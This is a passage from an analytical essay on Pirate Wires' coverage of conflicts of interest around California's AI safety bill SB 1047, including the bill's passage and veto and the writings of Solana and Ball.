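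Turning down $20 million would be good evidence that a person does not care much about money, if Hendrycks's account is accurate. But Alexander was openly on the bill's side, and calling the critics trolls does not answer them. He had a better argument against a different accusation, that the bill was a plot by the big AI companies to shut out smaller rivals. He pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it. That does not address Gorrell's article, which accused a small supplier of safety tools.

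The bill's opponents had financial interests too. Alexander quoted a report about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who wrote an opinion piece against SB 1047 for *Fortune*. Neither that piece nor the congressional statements that relied on her mentioned that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill. Pirate Wires had a connection of its own through Solana's job at Founders Fund, which Gorrell's article does not mention. The omission doesn't make anything in the article false, but the connection was worth disclosing in an article about other people's conflicts of interest.

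The legislature passed the bill despite the allegation. The Assembly approved it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by targeting only large and expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Alexander did not believe him and suspected the influence of wealthy donors, but neither explanation involves Gray Swan. A year later California enacted a different law, SB 53, which sets safety reporting requirements for large AI companies.

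Attacks on safety advocates' motives continued in 2025. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Fortune (2025) reported that he had called Open Philanthropy's grants "propaganda money".

### Gorrell and his colleagues

The Hendrycks article is the only known piece about effective altruism, AI companies or AI law under Gorrell's byline, unless "Reject Doomerism!!" also counts. Others may be behind the company's paywall. His colleagues wrote more about these subjects, and their opinions could easily be mistaken for his. Sanjana Friedman, for example, wrote the company's guide to SB 1047, published two days before his article. She correctly predicted that the bill would pass easily and that the only open question would be whether Newsom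 would veto it.

Solana's writing was the closest to Gorrell's in method but the furthest from it in tone. In a July newsletter (Pirate Wires, 2023), he wrote that incentives seemed to determine the entire debate about AI. He applied the idea that November in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Solana pointed out that two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to Open Philanthropy, whose funder, Moskovitz, had also invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Like Gorrell eight months later, he found a link between EA money and a company that might benefit.

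But Solana did not think money explained the board's behaviour. He described effective altruism as a doomsday cult whose members worship an evil AI god and compete for one another's approval, and he called one board member the "decel queen of darkness". Gorrell's article mentions that CAIS has ties to EA and believes AI might cause human extinction, but it does not try to refute or ridicule that belief. Gorrell objected to one man's position in a market, and a reader terrified of AI could have agreed with him.

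Solana was harder on his own side than Gorrell was. At the end of his essay, he asked why people in the technology industry had cheered for Microsoft, which might have gained control of a very powerful technology, and whether they had become a cult themselves. Gorrell raises no comparable doubts about the opponents of SB 1047 in his article. He repeats critics' claims that the bill was impractical and likely to throttle innovation, but does not give the case for it.

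Ball made the broadest attack in an essay published in August 2024, as the bill neared its final votes. He argued that effective altruists had gained influence over Wiener through years of shared work on housing policy, that they had formed a "doomer echo chamber", and that nearly everyone outside their movement opposed the bill. The last claim was wrong, at least about the public, if a poll that Alexander cites is accurate. In that poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% on wording that its supporters and opponents had agreed on.

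Ball also relied on Gorrell's article and linked to it for the details. He repeated the phrase "in all but name" but applied it to CAIS and Hendrycks himself, whereas Gorrell had used it for the Action Fund. Ball quoted Calvin on why the fund existed but left out his statement that Wiener's office had made the final decisions. Gorrell had printed that denial next to the claim, while Ball's readers had to follow the link to learn that anyone disputed the claim.

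Pirate Wires has since given these subjects more attention. In May 2026 Solana advertised for a full-time writer on the ideas behind AI, including effective altruism and AI safety, and told readers that this would be a major focus from then on. That August, Pirate Wires (2026) reported that stock market listings by the big AI companies could release well over $100 billion for charity, and that much of it would probably go through EA-aligned organisations such as Coefficient Giving. Gorrell had written about the same funder two years earlier, but nothing links him to the later article.
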